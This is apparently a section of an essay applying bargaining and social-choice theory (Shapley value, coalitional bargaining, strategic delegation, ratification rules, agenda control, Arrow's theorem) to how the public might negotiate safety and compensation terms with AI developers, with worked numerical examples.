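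### What the Shapley value assumes

The Shapley value is the only division that meets four conditions: the players share the whole surplus, identical players get equal amounts, a player who never contributes gets nothing, and when two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two games. Neyman describes the value as a sort of average outcome, or an evaluation, before the game begins, of what players can expect.

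The first condition assumes that the parties reach an efficient agreement, which a large group may fail to do. The calculation also averages over all orders, so nobody has a lasting advantage from moving first or making the offers. It starts from what each coalition can produce and assumes no externalities, meaning that this amount does not depend on what everyone else does.

These results can all fail when the developer contracts with each person separately. Suppose the developer needs the consent of 50 of 99 people, who lose nothing by consenting. The Shapley value gives the public half of the surplus. But if the developer makes each person a take-it-or-leave-it offer, each does better by accepting a trivial sum than by refusing, so the developer keeps almost everything. If the project also harms people whether or not they sign, they can end up worse off than with no project, like the three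 communities that together lost 30. In the threshold game, the Shapley value never leaves anyone worse off than with no agreement.

Even without take-it-or-leave-it offers, competition among the people may leave them with nothing. The "core" is the set of divisions that no coalition could improve on by leaving. Suppose the developer needs 98 of 99 people. If any one of them gets a positive amount, the developer and the other 98 could exclude her and split her share. The only division in the core therefore gives the developer everything, while the Shapley value gives the public 98 per cent. If the developer needs all 99, it can't exclude anyone, and every division that leaves nobody with a loss is in the core.

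### Threats by subgroups

*The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution* (Compte and Jehiel, 2010) extends Nash's solution to bargaining in which coalitions might leave. The extended solution is the division in the core with the largest product of the players' payoffs. Vohra and Ray derive a similar solution from a set of axioms. Both solutions use what a coalition could get by leaving only to rule out divisions, and do not subtract it from the payoffs.

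For example, a developer and two people can produce 1 together, and the two people could produce 0.6 without the developer, perhaps with a freely available model. If the pair left, they could take 0.3 each. An equal three-way split already gives each of them a third, so threatening to leave doesn't raise their share.

If the pair could produce 0.8, they could take 0.4 each, so both would leave if offered an equal three-way split. Vohra and Ray's solution then gives one of the two people 0.4, while the other person and the developer get 0.3 each. This keeps the pair from leaving, because they leave only if both of them gain. The pair gets 0.7 in total, whereas subtracting the 0.8 first and splitting the remaining 0.2 equally between the two sides would give them 0.9. The unequal terms resemble divide-and-conquer offers, but they follow from a rule for dividing the surplus, not from the developer's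 tactics.

Vohra and Ray also require a coalition that threatens to leave to divide its proceeds by the same rule, which makes some threats less credible. Suppose either of two people can supply the one consent that a developer needs. In the core, the developer can play them off against each other until both get nothing. But according to Vohra and Ray, if the developer left with one of them, the developer and that person would split the surplus equally, so the developer can credibly demand at most half.

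| Approach | Developer | The two people together |
|---|---|---|
| Take-it-or-leave-it offers | 1 | 0 |
| Core, and so Compte and Jehiel's solution | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Vohra and Ray's solution | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The two people merge | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The people gain a great deal from merging if the developer can otherwise use each of them as a threat against the other, but they gain nothing if those threats are not credible.

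The restriction on threats also makes agreement easier to reach. Suppose any two of three players can produce 0.8 and all three can produce 1. The core is empty, because giving every pair at least 0.8 would take a total of 1.2. Vohra and Ray's solution gives two of the players 0.4 and the third 0.2. They prove that an efficient agreement among everyone always survives if there are no externalities, players can pay each other freely, their relative bargaining weights are the same in every coalition, and the whole group can produce at least as much as any two separate parts of it combined.

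That guarantee doesn't hold when there are externalities. The pollution treaty among three identical countries failed because a country that left could count on the other two to keep cooperating. Vohra and Ray show that a treaty can also fail when the countries differ. Suppose the three differ in size or technical knowledge, and on their own would choose pollution control of 1, 2 and 3. A treaty among all three is worth 20.78 in total, but together they would need 20.97 to stay in it. The smallest country has the most to gain from leaving, and could get 7.74 because the larger countries would still provide most of the pollution control. A group of governments negotiating safety standards with a developer would have the same weakness if the standards also protected people in countries outside the group.

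Whether a coalition holds depends on what the others would do if a member left. Suppose three identical companies form a cartel, choose their output jointly and earn 36, or 12 each. If one left and the other two stayed together, it would earn 16. But the other two would earn only 8 each, and they could earn 9 each by splitting up, so they would split up. The company that left would then earn 9 as well. Since it can foresee this, it stays and earns 12. Vohra and Ray conclude that inefficiency arises when the damage from leaving would be limited. Members stay if leaving would end all cooperation, but they leave if it would do only moderate damage.

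### When developers have rivals

So far, no other company could take the developer's place. If the public has something that every developer needs, such as permission to build or to use people's data, rivals raise the public's share. Suppose any one of m developers can carry out a project that needs a share q of a large public. For the developers' side to complete the group, all m of them must arrive after time q, so together they get

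(1 − q)^m.

At a threshold of one half, a single developer gets 50 per cent of the surplus, while three developers get 12.5 per cent between them. Facing three developers, a merged public would get 75 per cent, less than the 87.5 per cent its members get in total by bargaining separately. The most important competition is now among the developers, so the public has less need to organise at this threshold.

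A merger can also raise two groups' shares when they deal with different developers in unconnected markets. Chae and Heidhues, in *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, study cable companies that bargain with local broadcasters. Suppose two communities each bargain with a different developer over a surplus of 1. The communities dislike risk, with utility equal to the square root of money, and the developers care only about average profit. Separately, each community gets a third. If they pool their winnings and split them equally, they get about 46 per cent in each market. They can bargain more boldly because, if one negotiation fails, each community still gets half of the winnings from the other negotiation. Chae and Heidhues distinguish this better fallback from a further advantage, which is that the members share the risk of a breakdown.

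Competition works against the public when a developer's rivals can operate without the public's agreement. Vohra and Ray's formulas for competing companies can illustrate this. Suppose three developers sell the same service at a price of 14 minus their total output, and each unit costs them 2 to produce. Each sells 3 units and makes a profit of 9. The public then asks for safety measures that would raise a developer's cost per unit to 4.

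| Developers that accept | Profit of each that accepts | Profit of each that refuses | Output without the safety measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9 | 9 |
| One | 2.25 | 12.25 | 7 |
| Two | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Three | 6.25 | – | 0 |

A developer that accepts alone loses 6.75, three-quarters of its profit, so the public would have to pay it at least that much. The developer stops producing its 3 units of unsafe output, but its rivals expand, so the total falls by only 2. If all three developers accept, each loses only 2.75, and the public can eliminate all 9 units for a total of 8.25.

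With more rivals, a separate deal achieves even less. If there were eleven such developers, each would earn 1, and one whose cost rose to 4 could not sell anything. A developer without rivals would earn 36, or 25 after accepting the safety measures. It could afford far more costly terms, but a dissatisfied public would have no competitor to turn to.

An agreement with all three developers holds only if none of them gains by leaving. If a developer expects the other two to keep to the safety measures, it can earn 16 by refusing, so it will demand 9.75 to accept. If all three reason like this, they demand 29.25 in total. If the agreement instead lapses for everyone as soon as one developer refuses, a developer that refuses earns 9, so each will accept for 2.75. Like the collapse of the cartel, this clause makes leaving unprofitable. But it also lets one stubborn developer end the protection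 that the other two were willing to provide, and the public may then be tempted to hold those two to the agreement after all. If the developers foresee that, they will each demand 9.75 again.

Differences between developers make a joint agreement harder to hold together. In one of Vohra and Ray's cartels, three companies have unit costs of 1, 3 and 5. Their joint profit would be 121, but their separate demands could total 121.78, because each could leave and expect the other two to stay together. In a research race, the main threat to an agreement is that two companies will leave together. If pooling research is productive enough, two companies together can expect more than two-thirds of the prize when they race against the third. A consortium of all three then has to give two members more than a third each, even if all three are identical. A public that wanted to bind every developer to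 a single agreement might therefore have to offer some of them better terms than others.

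## Representatives and ratification rules

Eight billion people cannot all negotiate directly, so they need a delegate, which is a person or body with the authority to negotiate for a group. The choice of delegate and the rules for approving a deal can change its terms, even if the group members' wishes stay the same.

### The advantage of tied hands

Schelling argued that negotiators can gain by giving up some of their freedom to choose. Suppose a buyer values a house at $20,000 but sends an agent who is authorized to pay at most $16,000, and nobody can change these instructions for several months. If the seller knows this, would accept $16,000 and has made no similar commitment, the house sells for $16,000. An agent may also have motives that the client lacks. An insurance company's threat to sue over an accident is more convincing than the driver's, because the company has a reputation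 to protect in future claims.

Suppose the public and a developer are splitting a surplus of 1, and both get nothing without a deal. Under the Nash bargaining solution, each gets half. If the public instead appoints a delegate who bargains as if their disagreement payoff, d, were 0.4, which economists call strategic delegation, the delegate obtains (1 + d)/2, or 0.7. The public would still get 0 without a deal, so the extra 0.2 comes entirely from the choice of delegate.

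The public could choose a delegate who dislikes AI risk more than most people do, or it could write a contract that gives its delegate a reason to reject poor deals. If she receives 5 per cent of whatever the public wins, and 0.02 if the talks fail, she gains from a deal only if the public gets more than 0.4. Kirstein (2024), in *Strategic delegation in Nash bargaining*, finds that the best contract of this kind combines a small share with a high reward for failing to agree, and that it doesn't depend on the delegate's bargaining skill.

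If everyone knows the size of the surplus, an even tougher delegate does better, but toughness is risky when the size is uncertain. Suppose the surplus is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the public has to choose its delegate before anyone knows the amount. A delegate who insists on more than 0.4 will then reject every deal if the surplus turns out to be below 0.4.

| Disagreement payoff the delegate acts on | Chance of a deal | Public's average payoff | Developer's average payoff |
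|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.17 | 0.01 |

The public does best with a value of about a third. The developer then loses more than the public gains, because the two sides miss some worthwhile deals.

The developer can also appoint a tough delegate. In this example, each side's choice of delegate is a best reply to the other's when both delegates act on a disagreement payoff of 0.25. Half of all possible deals then fail, and each side averages about 0.19, compared with 0.25 if neither used a delegate. Jones likewise finds in *Have your lawyer call my lawyer* that both sides often lose when both delegate strategically.

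A commitment also has to survive the other side's attempts to undo it. Schelling imagines a buyer who bets a third party $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. A developer could similarly lobby a legislature to loosen its negotiator's instructions. Schelling also concludes that if both sides can make absolutely binding offers, the first offer wins. A public that needs months to appoint a delegate will probably be second.

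### Ratification and the two-level game

A group can also constrain its delegate by requiring ratification, a vote to approve any deal before it becomes binding. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes such negotiations as a two-level game, in which the delegate bargains with the other side at one table and with constituents at another. The "win-set" is the set of deals that the constituents would approve. A smaller win-set makes agreement less likely but can bring the group better terms. During the Panama Canal negotiations, for example, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty had to be acceptable to at least 67 senators.

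Suppose a tenth of the public opposes any deal with a developer. Each of the others would accept a deal that gives the public at least some minimum share of the surplus, and these minimums are spread evenly from 0 to 0.72. Without a vote, the two sides would split the surplus equally.

| Votes needed to ratify | Smallest public share that passes | Public's share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
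| 75% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 100% | None | No deal |

Requiring a simple majority does not change the outcome here, because the delegate would have won 0.5 without it. The voters' minimum of 0.4 works like an outside option, whereas the delegate who won 0.7 treated 0.4 as a disagreement payoff.

In *Strategic Ratification*, Humphreys argues that such calculations underestimate voters. A rejected deal often leads to new talks, so people who would prefer the deal to nothing may still vote it down to get a better one. In Humphreys' model, a ratifier who can do this helps negotiators even when the ratifier prefers every possible deal to no deal, unless negotiators are very impatient and the surplus is hard to divide. The model concerns public goods, and the effect can disappear if each party cares only about its own share, so the model fits bargaining over shared safety better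 than bargaining over a cash settlement.

Ratification also makes a delegate's promises less reliable. Putnam calls it "involuntary defection" when a negotiator wants to keep a promise but cannot get it ratified. A developer that doubts whether the public will ratify a deal has reason to demand better terms, and it may feign doubt to get them. It may also be able to claim that its own board or investors would reject a concession. Putnam observes that a dictatorship's diplomats cannot easily claim that domestic pressure rules out a concession. For the same reason, a founder who controls a company's board would struggle to claim that the board will refuse.

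Divisions within the public can make a deal easier to reach. In an example of Putnam's, 45 per cent of people rank option A first, no agreement second and option B last. Another 45 per cent rank them in the reverse order, and the remaining 10 per cent rank B first, A second and no agreement last. Each option would win 55 per cent in a vote against no agreement. If A is a delayed release of a model and B is an immediate release with compensation, the negotiators can choose either one. If 90 per cent had ranked A first and B last, only A could pass.

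### Supermajorities and the right to propose

In Putnam's account, members of a group vote on a deal, but the deal may also divide the gains unequally among them. In *Group bargaining*, Sethi and Yoo (2024) model two groups that bargain over a fixed surplus and may differ in size and in the supermajority they need to ratify a deal. They find that a group's total share rises with its supermajority threshold and does not depend on its size.

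Sethi's *Rules for effective intergroup bargaining*, from the University of Utah, explains how a supermajority ratification rule makes it harder for an outsider to play a group's members off against each other. If a simple majority of the US Senate could ratify a treaty, Canada could propose one that was good for only 26 of the 50 states. Under a two-thirds rule, the treaty would have to be good for 34.

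In a simpler example, one developer bargains with a group of five. In each round, the developer proposes with probability one half, and otherwise a randomly chosen member does. A deal needs the developer's consent and k of the five votes. Each rejection shrinks the surplus by a tenth, so a member accepts any offer of at least 90 per cent of what she expects from another round.

Let G be the group's expected share and q the fraction of its votes that a deal needs. When the developer proposes, it buys only the votes it needs, for 0.9qG in total. When a member proposes, the developer receives 0.9(1 − G) and the group keeps the rest. Therefore

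G = ½ · 0.9qG + ½ · (1 − 0.9(1 − G)),

which gives G = 0.1/(1.1 − 0.9q). The size of the group drops out, since a deal that needs 60 of 100 votes has the same q as one that needs three of five. The group also makes half of the proposals whatever its size.

Now suppose that only two delegates can make the group's proposals, although all five members still vote. The other three can gain only if a proposer offers them something for their votes. Each will accept 90 per cent of what they expect from the next round, where they will again be offered only 90 per cent of what they expect from the round after. Because this reduction repeats, they will end up voting yes for almost nothing.

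| Votes needed | Group's share if all can propose | Group's share if only two delegates can propose |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 18% | 9% |
| 4 of 5 | 26% | 15% |
| 5 of 5 | 50% | 50% |

Under unanimity, the developer needs both delegates' votes, so the group's total does not fall, but the two delegates get all of it.

Sethi and Yoo also find that delegation to a subgroup reduces the group's total share, because the other members accept less. They measure inequality within a group by the Gini coefficient, a standard index of how unevenly people share something. Delegation increases inequality, although a larger committee of delegates reduces it. Inequality also rises with group size and falls as the supermajority threshold rises.

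Their real-world example is a 1944 treaty on sharing river water. The United States gained more water from the Rio Grande, which only Texas could use, and gave Mexico more from the Colorado River, which mostly supplied Californian farmers. The Senate had left important parts of the negotiation to its Foreign Relations Committee, whose chairman came from Texas. But ratification required 64 of the 96 senators, which limited how far Mexico could favour one state over another.

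Sethi and Yoo's result is consistent with the case for strategic delegation. The delegate who won 0.7 was tougher than the public and could settle on its behalf. In the example with five members, the delegates are not especially tough, and the developer can exploit the weakness of the members who vote but cannot propose. *Representing a democratic constituency in negotiations* (Cardona and Ponsatí, 2015) compares a delegate who has full authority with one whose deals need ratification. If the group can choose its delegate or set the ratification threshold, a majority prefers to give the delegate full authority. A majority prefers ratification only if the group can do neither, or if its delegates are unreliable enough.

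Sethi and Yoo's case for supermajorities is also weaker when some voters oppose every deal. Their groups bargain over a fixed surplus, which leaves out doubts about whether any deal is worth making. If a tenth of the world's people rejected any agreement with a developer, a threshold above 90 per cent would rule out every deal.

### Why one member may end up in charge

Members of a group may also disagree about how hard to push when they don't know what the other side will accept. *The Politics of Bargaining as a Group* (Anesi and Buisseret, 2023) begins with a two-period example in which five members make joint offers to an outsider. Only the outsider knows its resolve, meaning how much it would lose by agreeing.

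Suppose the group wants a developer to run safety tests this year and next. The tests cost the developer either 2 each year or 6 each year, with equal probability, and only the developer knows which. In return, the group offers to relax some other rule. A concession worth x to the developer makes each member worse off by x. Members value the tests differently, and their valuations can change from year to year.

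Next year, an offer of 6 would certainly succeed, while an offer of 2 would have a 50% chance. A member who values the tests at 15 prefers to offer 6, which gives her 9 instead of an average of 6.5. A member who values them at 8 prefers to offer 2, which gives her an average of 3 instead of a certain 2. If the members knew the developer's cost, they would agree on what to offer, because everyone wants the lowest offer that the developer will accept. The table shows what this knowledge would be worth to each of them.

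| Member's valuation | Who chooses the offer | Payoff if cost is unknown | Average payoff if cost is known | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Herself | 9 | 11 | 2 |
| 15 | Someone with a valuation of 8 | 6.5 | 11 | 4.5 |
| 8 | Herself | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | Someone with a valuation of 15 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Information is worth more to a member when someone with a different valuation makes the decision, because it stops that person from offering too much or taking too big a risk.

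The group can learn the developer's cost by making a low offer this year, which only a low-cost developer will accept. The offer has to be a little above 2, because a low-cost developer could refuse, pass for a high-cost one, and receive 6 next year. If next year counts a quarter as much as this year, the offer has to be 3.

In one example, a member values this year's tests at 10, and everyone's valuation next year is equally likely to be 8 or 15. The safe offer gives her 4 this year, and the low offer gives her 3.5 on average, which is 0.5 less. If she bargains alone, the information she gains from the low offer is worth 1.5 next year, or about 0.38 today, so she makes the safe offer. If the five members decide by majority vote, that information is worth about 2.05 next year, or 0.51 today, so she prefers the low offer.

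Anesi and Buisseret prove that a member wants more aggressive offers than they would if they decided alone, under any voting rule that does not make that member the sole decision-maker. In the two-period example, the effect disappears for this year's majority if valuations never change, because its members know they will also decide next year.

The same uncertainty can lead a majority to give up its power. Suppose two of the five members value this year's tests at 8, two value them at 15, and the fifth values them at 10. Under majority rule, the fifth member joins the two who value the tests at 8 in voting for the low offer, which leaves an even chance of no tests this year. Compared with the safe offer, the two members who value the tests at 15 each lose 3 on average.

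They can prevent this by making the fifth member sole decision-maker for both years. She then no longer risks losing control next year, so she makes the safe offer. The two keenest members expect to do worse next year, mainly because the safe offer leaves the developer's cost unknown, but the present value of that loss is only about 0.6 each. They and the fifth member all prefer the change, and the three of them are a majority.

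The group could instead give its two keenest members joint control, which would also ensure a safe offer. But in Anesi and Buisseret's full model, where the group can revise its rules in every period, joint control does not last either. Eventually the members' valuations lead two joint rulers to hand control to one of them. A sole ruler never has to give it back, because each period's rules determine how the group can change them. Authority therefore ends up with a single member with probability one.

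This result depends on members caring mainly about the near future and on the outsider's resolve changing from time to time, so there is always something new to disagree about. A constitution that ordinary votes cannot change would block the process. The model also suggests that a public might hand over its authority voluntarily when many people urgently want a deal and fear that a divided majority will lose it.

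### Capture and poor information

A sole delegate is an obvious target for bribery. The contract that made a delegate tough gave her 5 per cent of the public's winnings, so a deal that wins the public 0.7 earns her 0.035. If she settles for 0.5 instead, she loses only 0.01, while the developer gains 0.2. Any secret payment from the developer between 0.01 and 0.2 therefore leaves them both better off at the public's expense. A larger share would make her more expensive to bribe, but the public would keep less. Ratification gives some protection, since a public that demands at least 0.6 would reject the deal at 0.5.

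Having several decision-makers does not rule out corruption. Kung, Wang and Wen, in *Group Corruption via Sequential Bargaining in a Hierarchical Organization*, model an outsider who makes back-door deals with members of an authority. The bargaining moves along a chain from one decision-maker to another, and there is an equilibrium in which the outsider compromises the authority's decision. A developer may be able to influence a delegate without money, by offering future jobs or privileged access to its models, or by becoming the delegate's main source of technical advice.

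Negotiators can also work together legitimately in ways that hurt some constituents. Putnam points out that each negotiator wants the other's side to ratify the deal, so both have reason to direct concessions towards undecided voters instead of those who stand to lose most. A delegate sometimes welcomes pressure from the other side. At the 1978 Bonn economic summit, the German chancellor Helmut Schmidt appeared reluctant to increase public spending, but privately favoured it and let other governments push him into it.

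An honest delegate can still make poor deals because the developer knows its own costs and usually knows more about what its systems can do. The public may also struggle to tell whether a modest deal reflects a weak delegate or a strong opponent. *Bargaining on Behalf of Others and How to Fix It* (Hwang, 2025) models voters or union members who may replace representatives for not bargaining aggressively enough, and links this to political gridlock and strikes.

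Publicity helps with some of these problems and worsens others. It makes secret deals harder, and Schelling notes that negotiators can stake their reputations on a position only if others can see whether they retreat from it. But Putnam argues that public attention often brings in people who worry less about failing to reach agreement, which shrinks the win-set. Talks could stay private until there is a draft, as long as the public sees all the terms, including any payments to the delegate, before voting.

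### Who could authorise a delegate for humanity

A loyal delegate still serves only the people who chose her. Suppose a developer's home country has 4 per cent of the world's population, and a project would bring that country's voters benefits of 10 but do 100 of harm, spread evenly across the world. The voters bear 4 of the harm and gain 6 overall, so a loyal delegate approves the project, while everyone else loses 96. A higher ratification threshold in the home country might win its voters a larger payment, but it would do nothing for foreigners, and people not yet born have no vote in any country.

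The simplest proposal is to rely on the developer's home government, which already has the legal authority to give the developer orders through its regulators and through officials, such as attorneys general, who sue on the public's behalf. Other governments can add some pressure by setting conditions for selling AI services in their countries. But this gives the most influence to people in large, rich markets, and a developer can stay out of a small country that asks for too much.

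Governments could instead appoint a joint negotiator by treaty. This would cover far more people, but it raises the problem of how to count them. In the United Nations General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Votes in proportion to population would give India and China together about a third of the total. Either way, some governments would speak for people who cannot vote them out. The deal could also fail at national ratification. If 20 countries must all ratify it and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all do is 36 per cent.

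In *Representation in Multilateral Democracy*, Scherz considers how the European Union can represent people as equal individuals while its member peoples also recognise one another. A global version might require approval from both governments and an assembly that represents individuals. This would make it harder for a few small states, or a few very populous ones, to decide for everyone. However, it would also shrink the win-set, and the world as a whole lacks the elections and courts that the European Union has.

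Campaign groups and scientific bodies could speak for people governments neglect. They can supply expertise and expose bad terms without waiting for a treaty. But they usually appoint themselves, and the people they claim to represent cannot dismiss them. That may be acceptable for an adviser or critic, but it is harder to defend for someone who can sign away other people's rights.

Future people would need a trustee to represent them. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who advises public bodies and reviews their decisions but cannot overrule them. A trustee with a veto could protect future people better, but they can't instruct her, remove her or ratify her deals, so none of the usual checks on a delegate would work. Two honest trustees could also reach opposite conclusions, for example if one cared most about preventing a catastrophe and the other about not delaying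 cures that future patients will need.

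## Voting, agenda control and simulated agreement

To instruct a delegate or produce a proposal for a ratification vote, a population needs a collective choice rule, a procedure that turns many individual preferences into one group decision. An outsider can exploit weaknesses in the common rules.

### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Suppose three groups of equal size have to agree on one position before talks with AI developers begin. The first group fears a catastrophe. The second wants steady progress under supervision. The third is small companies and their customers. They think licensing would let the largest developers take over the market, and they would rather everybody stopped than accept it.

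| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pause | Licences | Free development |
| 2 | Licences | Free development | Pause |
| 3 | Free development | Pause | Licences |

Majority preferences can form a cycle, as the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. For example, two-thirds of the public might prefer a pause in AI development to licensing, two-thirds might prefer licensing to free development, and two-thirds might prefer free development to a pause. Whatever position the public's delegate took, the developer could then name another that two-thirds of the public liked better.

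The order of voting then decides the outcome. If the public first votes between a pause and licences, the pause wins but then loses to free development. Whichever option enters last wins, so a developer that wants free development only has to make sure it enters last.

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether some other procedure could do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out the conditions he imposed on a procedure for ranking three or more options:

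- it works for every possible combination of individual rankings;
- it always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle;
- if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group;
- the group's ranking of any two options depends only on how individuals rank those two;
- there is no single person whose preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all of them.

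A rule that violates the fourth condition lets an outsider change the result by adding options. Suppose the three groups give 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last, and all three options tie with 3 points. The developer then adds a fourth option, free development with less published safety data, which every group ranks just below free development. The groups now give 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Free development, the developer's favourite, wins with 6 points, ahead of licences with 5, a pause with 4 and the new option with 3.

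Arrow's theorem applies only to procedures that use rankings alone, which ignore how strongly people feel, unlike Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities. The theorem also requires them to handle every combination of rankings, though real opinions are often more orderly. If the third group preferred licences to a pause, licences would beat both alternatives. More generally, majority cycles cannot arise if the options lie on a single line and each person likes an option less the farther it is from her favourite in either direction. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite then beats every other option.

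### Policies with several dimensions

A deal with a developer usually has several dimensions, such as the pace of development, the amount of testing, and how compensation is divided. In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), the political scientist Richard McKelvey studied voters who prefer whichever policy is closer to their ideal. With two or more dimensions, there is almost never an unbeatable policy, and when there is none, a chain of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to a much wider range of preferences. An agenda setter, meaning whoever decides which proposals the group votes on, can therefore steer the group to almost any outcome, even one that everyone likes less than some alternative.

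Suppose, for example, that a developer has offered to divide a payment among three regions, giving each 30, and each region cares only about its own share. The developer then proposes three changes, one after another.

| Proposal | Region A | Region B | Region C | Total | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original offer | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 | – |
| First change | 35 | 35 | 0 | 70 | A and B |
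| Second change | 40 | 0 | 5 | 45 | A and C |
| Third change | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | B and C |

Every change wins two of the three votes, yet all three regions end up worse off than at the start, and the developer pays 15 instead of 90.

The regions in this example never look ahead. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, point out that the agenda setter also needs to know everybody's preferences, and needs voters to act on even tiny differences between proposals. The rules must also let her start from the existing policy and move away from it. Anglo-American parliamentary procedure normally puts the existing policy to the vote last, so the final proposal has to beat it. Under that rule, the developer would have to give two of the regions more than 30 each, for a total of more than 60.

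Feld and colleagues also find that a group is much easier to move towards the centre of opinion than away from it. They measure this with the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every median line. A median line has no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. If opinion is nearly balanced around a centre, the yolk is small, and an agenda setter who wants an extreme outcome needs a long series of proposals that swing back and forth, which voters would probably notice.

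Voters who look ahead are harder to fool, but foresight doesn't always protect them. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, study an agenda setter who chooses each proposal after seeing the previous vote. The winner of each round becomes the default for the next, and the winner of the last round takes effect. In their example there are four policies, and the agenda setter, here a developer, prefers W to X, X to Y, and Y to Z. The existing policy is Z. There are three rounds and three voters, with these rankings:

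| Voter | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | Z, W, X, Y |
| 2 | X, Y, Z, W |
| 3 | Y, Z, W, X |

Working backwards from the last round gives the result.

1. In the last round, the developer proposes its favourite among the policies that a majority prefers to the default. A default of Z therefore leads to Y, a default of Y leads to X, and a default of X leads to W.
2. With two rounds left and Z as the default, the developer proposes Y. Accepting it leads to X and rejecting it leads to Y. Voters 1 and 2 prefer X, so Y passes and the outcome is X. By the same reasoning, a default of Y at this stage leads to W.
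3. In the first round, the developer again proposes Y. Accepting it now leads to W and rejecting it leads to X. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W, so they accept.

The developer gets its favourite policy, W, even though all three voters prefer the policy they started with and none of them has made a mistake.

Ali and colleagues call a problem "manipulable" if, for every policy except the agenda setter's favourite, there is another that both she and a majority prefer. They prove that in such problems she always gets her favourite policy, given enough rounds. Problems with three or more dimensions are almost always manipulable. So is any problem to which the agenda setter can add side payments, unless the voting rule gives someone a veto. With side payments and simple majority rule, three rounds are enough. A developer that sets the agenda could therefore gain by combining compensation with a proposal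 to weaken a safety rule.

Ali and colleagues note that the agenda setter has much less power in models where the group can reopen the question indefinitely, so she has a reason to invent a deadline. A public could respond by voting on safety and compensation separately and being suspicious of a developer's claims of urgency.

### The power of the default

An agenda setter can also do well when the issue has only one dimension and there is only one vote. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a take-it-or-leave-it proposal. If voters reject it, a default set by law or history applies.

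Suppose safety rules range from 0, meaning no requirements, to 100, the strictest possible. The median voter wants 60 and accepts any proposal at least as close to 60 as the default. The developer makes the proposal and wants the lowest number it can get. The last column shows the result if a regulator that wants the highest number makes the proposal instead.

| Default | What the median voter accepts | Result if the developer proposes | Result if the strict regulator proposes |
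|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 30 | 30 to 90 | 30 | 90 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 70 | 50 to 70 | 50 | 70 |
| 100 | 20 to 100 | 20 | 100 |

With a default of 100, the developer gets 20, because 20 and 100 are equally far from 60. With a default of 70, it gets only 50. If the default is no rule at all, the developer doesn't need to propose anything.

So the default matters as much as the vote. If a developer writes the question, campaigners who win a complete ban may lose most of it in the first referendum. They would have ended up with a stricter rule if the default had been 70. The agenda setter gains nothing when the default is already what the median voter wants.

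Romer and Rosenthal's own agenda setter, like the strict regulator, uses a bad fallback as a threat. The setter is an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest possible budget and can threaten voters with a very small one. Oregon law tied each school district's fallback budget to its spending in 1916. Romer and Rosenthal therefore predicted that, other things equal, districts that had spent less in 1916 would end up spending more. They also warned that making public programmes start from a budget of zero every few years could raise spending.

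A supermajority requirement makes the default harder to change. Suppose voters' ideal levels are spread evenly from 20 to 100. Under simple majority rule and a default of 100, the developer gets 20. If it needs two-thirds of the votes, it has to win over people whose ideal is about 73, and they would reject anything below about 47. If the default is 70 under the same two-thirds rule, the developer cannot get any reduction passed. But if no rules exist, a supermajority requirement makes them harder to introduce.

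Letting other people offer alternatives would weaken the agenda setter more directly, since someone could propose 60. Real voters are also less predictable than those in the model. Rosenthal (2012) acknowledges in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". In the referendums that Lupia (1992) models, voters know more about the existing policy than about the proposal, are unsure what the agenda setter wants, and may have credible endorsements to guide them. Such voters might reject a developer's proposal of 50 simply because it came from the developer.

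### Whether a group can hold consistent judgements

So far, voters have only had to choose between policies. A group that bargains also has to give reasons, answer counter-arguments and apply its principles to new cases. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, show that a group can fail at this even if every member is perfectly rational.

In one of their examples, three employees who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable.

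| Employee | Serious danger? | Effective device? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each of the three reasons, yet everyone rejects the conclusion. If the group votes on the reasons and follows the results, it buys a device that no member wants to pay for. If it votes on the conclusion, it cannot use its own stated views to defend its decision.

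The same thing could happen when a public decides whether to accept a slower release of AI models in return for more testing. A developer that opposes the tests would want a single vote on the conclusion, while one that sells testing services would want three votes on the reasons, and either could get the result it prefers without changing anyone's mind.

List and Pettit prove that the problem goes beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it must accept any combination of rational individual judgements, count all members equally and apply the same rule to every question. A group can avoid the problem by giving up one of these requirements. For example, it could vote only on the reasons and derive the conclusion from them, though this would sometimes overrule its members' views on the conclusion.

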